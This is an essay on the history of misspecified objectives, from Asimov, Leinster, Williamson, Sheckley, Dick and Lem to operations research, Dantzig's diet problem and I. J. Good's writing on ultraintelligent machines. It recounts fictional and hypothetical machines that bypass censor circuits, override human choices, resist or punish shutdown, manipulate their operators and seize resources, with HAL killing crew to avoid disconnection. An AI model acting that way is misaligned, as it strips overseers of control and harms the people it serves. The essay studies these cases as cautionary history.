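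Ascher expected "even greater difficulties" than those caused by a wrongly worded instruction when the people analysing a problem overlook or misinterpret part of it, particularly a social or psychological part. A wrongly worded instruction is often noticed quickly, as on Baker's railroad, but a faulty analysis may go unnoticed because the program does what its designers intended and passes every test they thought of. In the notation used earlier, the first error is a mistake in writing down the score $V$, while the second is choosing a $V$ that, even when written down correctly, is a bad measure of the real value $U$.

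She argued that whoever wrote a decision-making program had already chosen which questions to ask and which facts were relevant, so the human's decision was "merely a last obvious step". This was her answer to people who defended such programs by saying that the computer only gathers and analyses information and a human being decides. A doctor who chooses among the signs that a machine has selected cannot consider the ones it left out. Wiener's remedy, mixed systems that keep a person in the loop, would still catch some errors, but not errors in what the machine presents.

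The survey's best example of optimization falls outside its "Literal Fulfilment" category. In Mel Carlson's "The Ultimate Copy" (1957), a computer combines data about a cigarette with theories of psychology to work out the advertisement that will produce the desired reaction. Sales of every other brand drop to zero, and then customers start raiding and rioting. Nobody worded an instruction badly in the ordinary sense, since the company wanted people to want its cigarettes, but it hadn't specified how much they should want them.

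### Rules that pull against each other

Asimov's "Runaround" (1942) was the first story to state his three laws in full. A robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool but does not mention that their lives depend on it. A gas near the pool could destroy the robot. Because Speedy is expensive, its makers have strengthened its third law, which requires it to protect itself. Donovan's casual order only weakly triggers the second law, which requires it to obey. The robot approaches until the danger outweighs the order, then retreats until the order outweighs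 the danger, and so circles the pool for hours.

Asimov gives no equations, but the idea is easy to put into one. Suppose the order pulls the robot in with a constant strength $a$, and the danger pushes it away with strength $b/r$ at a distance $r$ from the gas. The two balance when

$$r = \frac{b}{a}.$$

Farther out, the order wins and the robot comes closer. Nearer in, the danger wins and it backs away. With invented figures, and selenium lying 50 metres from the gas:

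| Order | Self-protection | $a$ | $b$ | Nearest approach | Reaches the selenium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Ordinary | 20 | 200 | 10 m | Yes |
| Casual | Ordinary | 5 | 200 | 40 m | Yes |
| Firm | Strengthened | 20 | 800 | 40 m | Yes |
| Casual | Strengthened | 5 | 800 | 160 m | No |

Neither the strengthened third law nor a casual order does harm alone. The people who strengthened the law could have tested it with firm orders and found nothing wrong, and Donovan had presumably given casual orders before without trouble.

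The men first try to drive Speedy back to them with oxalic acid, which breaks down in the heat and gives off the same dangerous gas. This raises $b$, but Speedy settles into a new circle. Powell then puts himself in danger by walking out into the sun. This triggers the first law, which overrides the other two.

The order to fetch selenium left out how much the selenium mattered. A better order would have prevented the trouble, so the story passes the rough test for a parable of this kind. It belongs in the category of literal execution, though, because Speedy never looks for a cleverer way to get the selenium. The engineers are in danger because the robot does too little.

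### Helpfulness without limits

*A Logic Named Joe* (Murray Leinster, 1946) puts a terminal called a "logic" in every home. A logic looks like a television with keys and connects to a "tank", a building full of recorded facts. Tanks across the country exchange data with each other. People use logics for phone calls, weather forecasts, bookkeeping and children's homework. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the story startlingly prophetic because it includes both the home computer and a kind of internet.

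Joe is a logic that leaves the assembly line with a defect too small for precision gauges to detect. The narrator, a repairman, says that it "wants to work right", unlike the robots in stories that decide to wipe out the human race. Joe starts exploring the tank, and soon every logic is offering to tell people how to do anything they want. Logics normally have censor circuits that refuse some questions on grounds of public policy, but Joe bypasses them because they hamper the service.

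One repairman jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife. The logic asks whether she is blonde or brunette, then recommends a green shoe polish ingredient that kills only blonde women and that he can hide in pea soup. A drunk man who wants to hide his condition from his wife gets a harmless cure that sobers him up in five minutes and later makes him rich. A fourteen-year-old boy gets a counterfeiting machine. There are 54 more robberies than usual in the next twenty-four hours.

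The stated objective is to give people what they ask for, and it leaves out everyone except the person asking. The problem gets worse on the second day of Leinster's story, when people start asking for things that would affect the whole species. A retired preacher gets the design for a transmitter that would cure humanity of lust. One group wants everyone to abandon the cities and live in the woods, and a gang of self-declared superior men asks about weapons. Another man asks how to bring in his preferred social system at once, without asking whether it would work.

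Some of this is deliberate misuse, because the gang wants to cause harm. But the repairman was joking, and so was the bank president who asked how to rob his own bank. Because the service answered their questions the same way as serious ones, it would have been dangerous even in a town with no criminals.

Joe also finds means that nobody suggested, which sets the story apart from Baker's and Asimov's. A woman called Laurine asks how to find "Ducky", an old boyfriend who turns out to be the narrator. His logic has an unlisted code, so the tank has no record that would locate him. To find him, Joe launches a secretarial service that exposes the private life of everyone in town. Anyone who tries to make a call must first type a name, and the screen then shows that person's age, income, debts and police record as a demonstration. When the narrator enters his own name, the screen asks if anyone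 ever called him Ducky.

In August 1961 an Ithaca newspaper, quoted by Ascher, reassured its readers about computers by saying that "one can always pull out the plug". Leinster had considered pulling the plug fifteen years earlier. His narrator begs a technician to shut down the tank, but the technician laughs at him because the tank does the computing for every business and carries all the calls. Without it, he says, people would go back to a kind of civilization "we have forgotten how to run". Joe's own off switch does work. Its owner, old Mr. Korlanovitch, turns it off on Sunday evening because he wants some quiet, and the whole service stops. Nobody knows why it stopped, so his children turn Joe on again on Monday.

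Leinster's narrator works out that a logic must be responsible and asks another logic where to find it. He is afraid that Joe will be suspicious, but the new service treats his question like any other request for information and gives him the address. An optimizer that treated its own removal as an obstacle would have lied. Near the start, the narrator wonders if Joe hid its difference from the factory to avoid being scrapped, but nothing in the plot depends on this. The story ends with Joe unplugged in the narrator's cellar and the narrator tempted to plug it in again and ask how an old man can stop being old.

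### Protection without limits

Astounding Science Fiction printed Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" in its July 1947 issue, under a line saying that to serve mankind was good but to protect was to destroy. Underhill, the hero, sells clumsy household androids. One evening he finds his own android clearing away an uneaten dinner. He has to say "stop" several times, in the right pitch and rhythm, and then tell it to set the table again.

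The next machines to arrive in Underhill's town need no such help. They are small black humanoids, all controlled by one brain on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They act within the law. They deposit money in the local bank to cover their obligations, offer every household a free trial, and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for service, because they have found this the most efficient way to liquidate private businesses. The bank stops lending to Underhill. One of his salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he doesn't have to work any more. When Underhill runs a stop light, the humanoid that pulls him over politely explains that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings" and that in time every car will have a humanoid driver.

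Underhill says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, and the humanoid replies that the Prime Directive makes this impossible. The directive includes "serve" and "obey" as well as "guard", but it does not specify how much safety is worth compared with anything else a person might want. If guarding people outweighs everything else, the machines must forbid any activity that carries even a one-in-a-million risk. In its review of *The Humanoids*, which reprints the story with its sequel, Kirkus Reviews says that the machines end up forbidding anything dangerous, exciting or new.

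The humanoids also treat unhappiness as harm. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* describes how they operate on the brains of people who resent their protection, removing the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be their inventor. He built them to end war and protected their central brain from human tampering so that nobody could turn it to other purposes. Now he tries to destroy it from a distance and fails, and the humanoids operate on him. Underhill is left with nothing to do but fold his hands and say that he is happy.

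Sledge's safeguard was a sensible precaution against deliberate misuse. It was also a mistake, because it prevented anyone from correcting a badly worded directive.

Troynovant points out that the directive of Williamson's humanoids makes the same basic points as Asimov's laws. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to let a person come to harm "through inaction", and it outranks the duty to obey. If the laws are ranked strictly, a robot that takes a broad view of harm has to refuse an order to hand over the steering wheel, and the humanoids use this reasoning to justify taking it. Asimov avoided this in "Runaround" by letting the laws vary in strength and counteract each other, but that leaves the engineers stranded. Under a strict ranking, the robot Speedy would have gone straight to the selenium, because obedience comes above self-protection.

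Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* uses "With Folded Hands" to illustrate how science fiction authors comment on each other's earlier stories. The idea that Williamson was answering Asimov is a critic's reading, not a documented link, but it is plausible because both men wrote for the same magazine and the same editor, John W. Campbell. In Campbell's own 1935 story "The Machine", a benevolent machine leaves humanity so that people will not stagnate through depending on it, whereas Williamson's humanoids face the same problem and stay.

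Asimov took the other side in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). In the story, machines manage the world economy and quietly push their opponents out of positions of influence, reasoning that harm to the machines would harm humanity, and the heroine approves. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that Asimov continued to favour the idea of a machine-run society. Both writers describe much the same behaviour but disagree about whether it is a disaster, which suggests that the gap between $V$ and $U$ may depend on whose $U$ it is.

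### A definition that keeps widening

The machine's goal stays the same in each of the stories so far, but it changes in *Watchbird* by Robert Sheckley (1953), published in the February issue of *Galaxy*. The government commissions flying machines that detect a would-be murderer's intention and stun him before he can act. Theory and Practice's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* explains that the makers cannot program the machines for every eventuality, so they give them the ability to learn on the job.

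Each watchbird shares what it learns with the others, and they come to count more and more acts as murder. They first stop people who attack other people, then slaughterhouse workers, because animals are alive too. They also stop an executioner and a surgeon in the middle of an operation. When they start protecting plants, farmers cannot harvest their crops and the country faces famine. They also treat switching off an engine as killing it, so they regard anyone who tries to switch off a watchbird as a murderer.

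The watchbirds' stated objective was to prevent murder, but it did not fix the definition of murder, and the machines were not required to ask a person before changing it. In Wiener's war game, by contrast, the definition of victory is wrong from the start and does not change. The watchbirds are closer to the learning machines of his 1954 warning, which could alter any rule built in as a preference.

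Theory and Practice attributes the catastrophe to learning combined with "absolute literal-mindedness". Sheckley combined the two in one machine seven years before Wiener did so in *Science*. There is no evidence that Wiener knew the story, and Samuel's program may have given him the idea instead.

The manufacturers respond by building armoured hawks to hunt the watchbirds, repeating their original mistake with a more dangerous machine, one designed to kill. The hawks have to learn as well, because their prey does, and at the end of the story one of them begins to consider what else there is to kill.

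### Orders that outlive their purpose

The machines in Miller's "Dumb Waiter" go wrong without learning and with hardly any intelligence. According to *Reviewing Miller, Part 3* from Worlds Without End, robot policemen still arrest jaywalkers and anyone else who breaks a long-forgotten law. They lock their prisoners in crumbling jails and bring them empty trays every day, so the prisoners starve. Rusting bombers still fly daily bombing missions, although they have no bombs left.

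The stated objective is the city's ordinary rule book plus its orders for the war. Both were written on the assumption that food and bombs would be supplied, and neither covers what to do once there is no city to run and no war to fight. A person doing the same job would notice the empty tray. This is a pure case of literal execution, and a cleverer computer would not make anything in the story worse and might well make things better.

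The survivors outside the city want to wreck the machines. The hero, Mitch, wants to reach the central computer and change its instructions, because he thinks people will need what it can do. Miller sides with Mitch. Among these authors, he is unusually optimistic about correcting such machines, which is reasonable because the computer in his story has no plan to prevent it.

In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), a network of automatic factories built to supply the population during a war keeps delivering goods after the war ends. The survivors want to make things for themselves, but the factories are using up the raw materials. When the survivors destroy a delivery, the factory replaces it. Its complaint form has room only for product defects, so to get its attention they report that the milk is "pizzled", a word they made up. The factory sends a representative to ask what the word means,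 but he will discuss only the milk and will not hand over production.

Dick's factories are meant to keep people supplied, but they have no workable condition for stopping. Wiener's bottle factory of 1960 also lacks one, though its owner loses only money. Dick's factories take ore and metal that everybody needs, an early case of what later writers called *resource acquisition*, the gathering of computers, energy or matter because they help with almost any goal. The survivors exploit this by piling up scarce tungsten where two factories will both find it, and the factories go to war over it.

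This breaks the factories, but when the survivors explore the ruins of the local one, they find that it has been firing capsules into the air. Each capsule holds tiny machines that start building a new factory where they land, and some of the capsules may be going into space. Nobody in the story told the network to reproduce, but reproducing is an efficient way to keep production going, and the people who attacked the factory had put production at risk.

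Dick's factory is therefore an optimizer in a way that Miller's city is not. Both keep running after the war because nobody told them to stop. Changing the program would solve the problem in Miller's city, if somebody had the authority to do it, but in "Autofac" it might already be too late for such a change to work.

### Perfect order

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem took the idea further in the twenty-fourth voyage of his space traveller Ijon Tichy, published in the 1950s. Tichy lands on a planet where shining discs lie in regular patterns, and one of the inhabitants explains how they got there. New machines had put the factory workers out of work, and they were starving because they had no money to buy the goods that filled the warehouses. The ruling class didn't want to give up its property, so it commissioned a machine to govern the planet and bring about perfect order. The machine turned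 the inhabitants into discs and arranged them.

Lem's joke is mainly about politics, since the planet already has enough food and its rulers would rather build a machine than share it. But it is also the simplest version of the parable among these stories. The rulers want an end to unrest and ask for order, without specifying that people must stay alive. The machine ends the unrest by turning people into discs, which are much easier to arrange.

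The machine resembles Père Dubarle's governing machine. It is even closer to Bostrom's paperclip factory, because in both the story and Bostrom's example people become raw material for something that scores well on the machine's goal. Neither likeness is evidence of borrowing. The story did not appear in English until 1976, so it is an unlikely source for American computer scientists before then.

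### Whether computing people read them

The best evidence that people who worked with computers read these stories comes from the magazine *Computers and Automation*. Ascher's bibliography shows that it printed six of the stories in her survey between 1957 and 1960, including Arthur C. Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God". The issue that carried her survey also had a history of compilers and a census of the computers in use, so its readers worked with the machines. The magazine printed "The Ultimate Copy" in 1958, a few months before Edd Doerr's "Cybernetic Scheduler", in which a college lets its registration computer advise students and assess the faculty, with chaotic results.

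Another of the six, George R. Price's "The Maker of Computing Machines" (1957), is an allegory in which the machines obviously stand for people. The Maker gives his machines the desire to reach goals and the ability to judge their success, change goals and pursue them by indirect means. He then sees that the next series will also need the goal of benevolence, but it is too late for the current series, which has invented hideous weapons. When his son wants to destroy the machines, the Maker says there is no need, because "They will do it for us." Even so, the story presented readers of a computer magazine with the idea that a machine able to pursue goals needs a good one before anyone switches it on.

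There is less evidence for the other stories. Ascher lists only one of the seven discussed at length here, "Dumb Waiter", which she cites from an anthology that Conklin edited in 1954. She quotes Asimov's laws from the same anthology but does not mention "Runaround". She also omits Leinster, Williamson, Sheckley and Wiener. She says that her survey is incomplete, so she may have read them, but her article does not show that she did.

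Astounding Science Fiction seems to have been aimed at technically trained readers. The issue that published "With Folded Hands" also has an article on the history of modulation and an editorial on the chemistry of Teflon, including its use in handling uranium hexafluoride for the Manhattan Project. Some of those readers very probably worked on computers, or soon would, so people in computing probably knew these plots. This does not prove that any particular engineer took a warning from them.

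## Wrong objectives in operations research, 1942–1965

While magazine writers wrote about imaginary machines that obeyed too well, analysts advising armies and companies were solving real optimization problems, and some of the answers were absurd. Their field, *operations research*, took shape in the Second World War, when scientists began to study how the armed forces used their existing equipment. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) defines it as a scientific way of giving executives a quantitative basis for decisions. Morse and Kimball had both served in the US Navy's Operations Research Group, and most of their examples come from the war.

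To recommend a plan, an analyst needs a number to rank the plans by. This number is the stated objective, which operations researchers called a measure of effectiveness or a criterion. Many of their cautionary stories are about choosing the wrong one.

### Guns that rarely hit anything

Early in the war, aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The British put anti-aircraft guns on some ships, but other services needed the guns too, and merchant crews got little training with them. People argued about the program for nearly a year before analysts went through the reports and found that the gunners had shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 per cent of attacks. By that measure the guns were hardly worth installing.

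But the guns were there to protect the ships. A pilot under fire aims badly, and a ship that escapes the bombs is just as safe whether or not the plane is shot down. The analysts therefore compared ships that had fired their guns with ships that had no guns or had not used them. In low-level attacks, the ships that fired were considerably more likely to escape, and the same was true in dive-bombing attacks. Morse and Kimball conclude that the guns were more than worth their cost, since they more than halved a ship's chance of being sunk.

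This comparison used records rather than an experiment, so the guns may not account for the whole difference. A crew that never fired may have been taken by surprise, and a surprised ship is presumably easier to hit. Still, the case shows how far a reasonable-sounding measure can mislead even when it is calculated correctly, as the 4 per cent figure was.

Morse and Kimball's convoy example has the same form. The measure that mattered was the share of ships lost on the crossing. Submarines sank about as many ships per attack from a large convoy as from a small one, so large convoys seemed no safer when judged by losses per attack. But an attack that sank three ships, to take an invented figure, would destroy 10 per cent of a convoy of 30 and only 5 per cent of a convoy of 60. The authorities enlarged the convoys, which also gave each one more escorts, and the U-boats eventually went elsewhere.

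The statistician Alexander Mood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, thought the gun analysis was still far too narrow. In *The Analysts' Bookshelf* (1953), he asked how anyone could have made the decision without knowing how often ships came under attack. He also wanted to compare the cost of the guns with that of the lost ships, and to estimate what the guns could have done elsewhere. Considering costs could reverse a conclusion. In another of Morse and Kimball's cases, anti-torpedo nets saved some ships, but fitting them to 590 vessels cost about twice as much as the ships and cargoes they saved.

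Mood also made up a sequel to a real case described by Morse and Kimball. An analyst had noticed soldiers queueing to clean their mess kits at two washing tubs and two rinsing tubs. Washing took three times as long as rinsing, so he suggested three tubs for washing and one for rinsing, and the queue practically vanished. In Mood's sequel, the mess sergeant recalls a visitor who thought that "the mission of the Army was to eliminate waiting lines". With everyone rinsing in one tub, the bacteria multiplied, and nearly a third of the unit fell ill. The sequel is a joke, not evidence that anyone got sick, but it shows an optimizer, here the analyst rather than a machine, improving the one quantity it measures and damaging another that nobody mentioned.

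### Sub-optimization

Charles Hitch, an economist at RAND, thought his colleagues spent too little time choosing objectives. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that they usually adopted "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". He wrote that working out an exact answer with the wrong criterion is equivalent to answering the wrong question.

His title refers to a difficulty that careful people face too. A large organization cannot make every decision at the top, so it divides decisions among departments. Each department has its own measure of success. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, a talk that elaborates on Hitch's article, defines *sub-optimization* as choosing among a fairly narrow list of options at a level below the highest. A department can then do well by its own measure while making the whole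 organization worse off.

One of McKean's examples is a sales department that tries to get the most sales per dollar of selling expense. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of every dollar of sales is profit before selling expenses. A small campaign costs \$10,000 and brings in \$100,000 of sales, while a large one costs \$50,000 and brings in \$400,000. The department prefers the small campaign because it brings in \$10 of sales per dollar spent, compared with \$8 for the large one. But the small campaign earns the firm \$40,000 after selling expenses, and the large one would have earned \$150,000. In another of McKean's examples, government offices use a similarly flawed measure, the number of letters written per typist.

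McKean also doubted that anyone could write down the true objective. A firm may want to maximize profit, but profits arrive in different years and carry different risks, so "maximum profit" has no definite meaning until the managers decide how much they dislike risk and waiting. Even then, the people choosing between trucks and railroads cannot trace every effect of the choice on profits, so they have to use a stand-in, such as the cheapest way to deliver within 48 hours. Wiener's later warning about the purpose put into the machine is therefore harder to heed than it sounds. If McKean is right, some gap between the stated and intended goals is normal, and the practical task is to keep checking how much harm it does.

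One remedy was to make departments pay for what they used, so they would notice costs they had been imposing on others. McKean thought this could work for uniforms, because soldiers who bought their own clothing would take better care of it. He was more doubtful about having them buy rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance.

### A weighted sum and some limits

The gun analysts compared two possibilities. *Linear programming*, which the mathematician George Dantzig made practical in 1947, can search an infinite number of them. The user chooses amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of various things to

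$$\text{maximize } c_1x_1 + \dots + c_nx_n$$

subject to limits of the form

$$a_{i1}x_1 + \dots + a_{in}x_n \leq b_i, \qquad x_j \geq 0.$$

In a diet, $x_j$ is the amount of food $j$, $c_j$ is how much each unit of it adds to the score, and $a_{ij}$ is how much each unit uses up of some limited quantity $i$, such as calories. The same method can minimize a cost or enforce a minimum amount of a vitamin.

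Each limit is a flat boundary, so the permitted combinations form a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. If there is a best score, at least one corner achieves it. Dantzig's *simplex method* starts at a corner, moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a better score, and stops when no neighbour is better. Corners are extreme combinations, and with a single limit each one is a diet of one food or of nothing. The score also doesn't account for people getting tired of a food, because the two-hundredth helping adds as much to it as the first.

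The simplex method's first large test was a diet problem. In 1945 the economist George Stigler had asked how cheaply a person could meet nine nutritional requirements by choosing among 77 foods. According to Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), he solved it largely by trial because he knew of no direct method. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators applied the simplex method to his data. After about 120 man-days they reached a minimum of \$39.69 a year, 24 cents below Stigler's figure.

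Stigler's diet relied heavily on flour, cabbage and dried beans. Professional dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much, because they allowed for taste, variety and even the prestige of foods. Stigler left these out on purpose and wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." He knew how his objective differed from what people want, while Dantzig learned it only when he tried to plan his own meals.

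### Dantzig's diet

In the early 1950s, after Dantzig had moved to RAND, his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let RAND's IBM 701 computer plan his meals. He set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and, to avoid the hunger of dieting, tried to maximize how full he would feel. He measured fullness as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods and told his wife, Anne, that he would eat whatever the computer prescribed. His colleague Ray Fulkerson pointed out that their solutions to such problems were normally for other people to follow.

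The first menu was odd but possible, except for 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source had listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so all of it counted as solid food. He decided that vinegar was not a food and ran the program again. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out.

A smaller version of the problem, which leaves out the vitamins and keeps only the limit of 1,500 calories, shows what was happening. Its figures are invented but roughly realistic.

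| Food (100 g) | Dry weight (g) | Calories | Dry weight per calorie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar, as entered | 100 | 20 | 5.00 |
| Vinegar, corrected | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Bouillon cubes | 96 | 200 | 0.48 |
| Bran | 90 | 225 | 0.40 |
| Molasses | 75 | 250 | 0.30 |
| Potatoes | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |

When calories are the only limit, the best plan spends all of them on the food with the most dry weight per calorie. If that food is capped, the remaining calories go to the food that ranks next by that measure. If a cube weighs 4 grams, the menus are as follows.

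| Change to the problem | Menu for the day | Score (g) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 kg of vinegar | 7,500 |
| Correct the vinegar | About 190 bouillon cubes | 720 |
| At most 3 cubes | 3 cubes, 656 g of bran | 602 |
| At most 50 g of bran | 3 cubes, 50 g of bran, 545 g of molasses | 466 |
| At most 50 g of molasses | 3 cubes, 50 g each of bran and molasses, 1.5 kg of potatoes | 404 |

The wrong figure for vinegar is an ordinary data error, and correcting it moves vinegar from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The bouillon came from a mistake in the problem itself. The data on it are right, and the menu is the best one for the problem as stated, but Dantzig had left out a limit on salt. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements didn't include one, the doctor said that most people had enough sense not to eat too much salt.

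Dantzig's own repairs followed much the same pattern as those in the table. He capped the cubes at three a day, and the computer's next menu included two pounds of bran. Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate it. He capped the bran, and got two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead. Every repair lowered the best possible score, so nobody looking at the score alone would have thought the menus were improving.

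The 500 gallons are hard to believe. Real vinegar has about 20 calories per 100 grams, so a limit of 1,500 calories would allow about two gallons. To get 500, the data would also have had to list vinegar as having almost no calories. Either the source contained a second error or the number grew in the nearly forty years before Dantzig published the story in 1990. The bouillon is more credible, since 200 cubes would contain roughly 1,500 calories.

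The machine could only print a menu, which a person read every evening, and the worst result was a mouthful of brine. The story therefore lacks an essential part of the runaway-optimizer parable, a machine that can act on its own answers. Anne finally took the useful ideas from the printouts and put her husband on a diet she devised, and he lost 22 pounds. Her arrangement was much like the mixed systems of people and machines that Wiener would later recommend.

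### Too many patches

Dantzig said that upper bounds on variables in linear programming began with his cap on bouillon cubes. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, was suspicious of this sort of repair. He was commenting on a lecture by the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who had considered judging a screen of warships by its chance of keeping enemy submarines out. Hitch replied that the surest way to prevent penetrations is probably to keep all the ships in harbour. An analyst can forbid that, but then the best answer seems to be extremely dense screens. The navy would then have fewer screens, perhaps too few to move enough shipping across the Atlantic, which was the reason for having them. He advised analysts to beware of criteria that they must repeatedly hedge with constraints to avoid absurd results.

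Dantzig's diet fits this warning closely, although Hitch doesn't mention it. Some limits do belong in the problem, such as a limit on salt, because too much is bad for anyone, whatever the objective. The cap on bran was a weaker repair because it ruled out one unpleasant menu without expressing what was wrong with it. Molasses took bran's place the next day, and with 500 foods available, the program could have kept finding substitutes.

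Hitch wanted analysts to start from the higher purpose instead, in this case the flow of shipping. He admitted that the field had no general theory for choosing a criterion. He suspected that many analysts avoided the subject because it involved value judgments, which they considered unscientific. They preferred to work on the mathematics, although in his experience their results depended far more on the criterion.

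### Whether writers on AI took it from here

Later writers on AI risk could have learned the lesson from operations research, but a link is hard to document. In 2025, Conversable Economist applied Dantzig's story to artificial intelligence, remarking that computers solve the problem as people have stated it, but by then the idea had long been familiar in writing about AI.

Russell's 2014 comment about unconstrained variables exactly describes the salt in Dantzig's bouillon. He used the language of optimization but illustrated the point with old tales. He may also have known the diet problem, since it is a standard teaching example. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, an introduction for students, still advises readers to look at an "optimal" menu before eating it. A shared mathematical training would explain the resemblance without anyone having borrowed a story.

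*Methods of Operations Research* came out nine years before Wiener described a war game won on points. Morse taught physics at MIT while Wiener taught mathematics there, but that connection does not show that Wiener took the idea from Morse. Wiener had already used the monkey's paw to make his point in 1949.

It is plausible that people discovered this problem independently, because the mistake is so easy to make. In 1979, *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis* still gave examples of how a badly chosen measure "has led an analyst (usually me) into error". As far as his account shows, Dantzig had read no warnings about literal-minded machines and learned about the problem by running a program and reading out the menu to his wife.

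## From a bad instruction to taking over resources, 1959–1993

Dantzig's computer could only print its menus. Wiener's bottle factory could act, but it ruined its owner simply by making bottles. In most of the stories so far, people suffer from getting too much of what they asked for. A machine that acquires resources can do harm even when it is asked for very little. Around 1990 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, reportedly remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the resources of the universe into computers.

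Philip K. Dick's self-reproducing factories had come close to this in 1955, but their task was to turn raw materials into goods, so their need for metal was predictable. In Minsky's example, the machine gathers materials that are not part of its stated task. Other writers had worked out parts of this idea over the previous three decades, usually without giving the machine a harmless goal.

### Good and the machine that acquires equipment

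I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the war, lectured at IBM on 17 December 1958 about machines modelled on the brain. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he supposed that someone had built a good enough machine for \$100 million and used it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines would take over every problem in science and technology and people would no longer need to work. Good thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation. The important thing, he thought, was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". The machines in "With Folded Hands" already had that aim, and Good didn't say what serving would involve.

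Elsewhere in the lecture he said that an organization learns if experience leads it to improve its procedure for achieving its aim. He added higher types of learning, in which the organization also improves its way of improving. The aim stays fixed in every type, so by this definition a machine that starts with a bad aim only gets better at pursuing it as it learns.

Good also expected little warning. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it was near a critical size, so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He valued work on ordinary programs that simulated intelligence on existing computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

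Six years later, Good (1965) returned to the subject in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. For this argument he cited three of his own earlier works: a book review from 1951, the IBM lecture, and "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", an essay from 1962. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

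The condition was odd because it relied on the machine to explain how people could control it. Good mentioned an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", although "the sign is uncertain".

Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed keeping such a machine under control, and said that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. He then described a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that this would not delay progress for long, because the machine could improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". The machine in his reply gathers hardware in order to improve itself. But Good was answering a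 story about an egotistical machine, and he didn't suggest that a dutiful one might do the same. He also didn't consider where the equipment would come from or who might have to do without it.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, quotes his answer to people who thought they could simply switch off the power. Good argued that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and advise paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

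The first few steps are only advice, which would look reasonable and which the owners are free to reject. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines as they watch that of politicians, but he did not explain why the machine would want to stay switched on. Designers could avoid the problem by leaving out vanity and ambition if only a vain or ambitious machine would resist being switched off, but this would not work if any machine with a job to finish has a reason to resist.

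Muehlhauser also credits the 1970 paper with the idea of "pointless" optimization by machines. In the passage he quotes, Good says that if people died out, a society of machines might carry on in a complex and interesting way with nobody there to be interested. Good's worry is about whether machines are conscious, and it resembles later examples of machines with trivial goals only in its bleakness.

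### Colossus, HAL and their successors

Novelists and film-makers also took up the problem of switching a machine off. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, and the two demand to communicate. When their makers cut the connection, the machines launch missiles until they get it back. Colossus comes to rule the world and wants an island cleared for a larger successor.

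The island is a clear case of resource acquisition, but Colossus got its most important resource, the missiles, from its owners. In the same year, a writer named Cade, quoted by Muehlhauser, argued that a government would get worse decisions from its machine if it restricted the machine's information, but would practically surrender the country to the machine if it didn't. Any nation that restricted its machine would also risk domination by one that had not. Owners therefore have a reason to supply the resources that are useful to a machine, so it may not have to seize anything.

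HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew after two of them suspect it of a fault and plan to disconnect it. It tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to put at risk. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same title, the trouble comes from conflicting orders to report accurately and to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. Letting HAL tell them the purpose would have prevented the deaths, so by the rough test used earlier the story is closer to a parable than a revolt. The story also gives a reason for resisting disconnection that Good left out, which is that a disconnected computer cannot complete its mission. HAL doesn't need to gather resources because it already controls the doors, the air and the life support.

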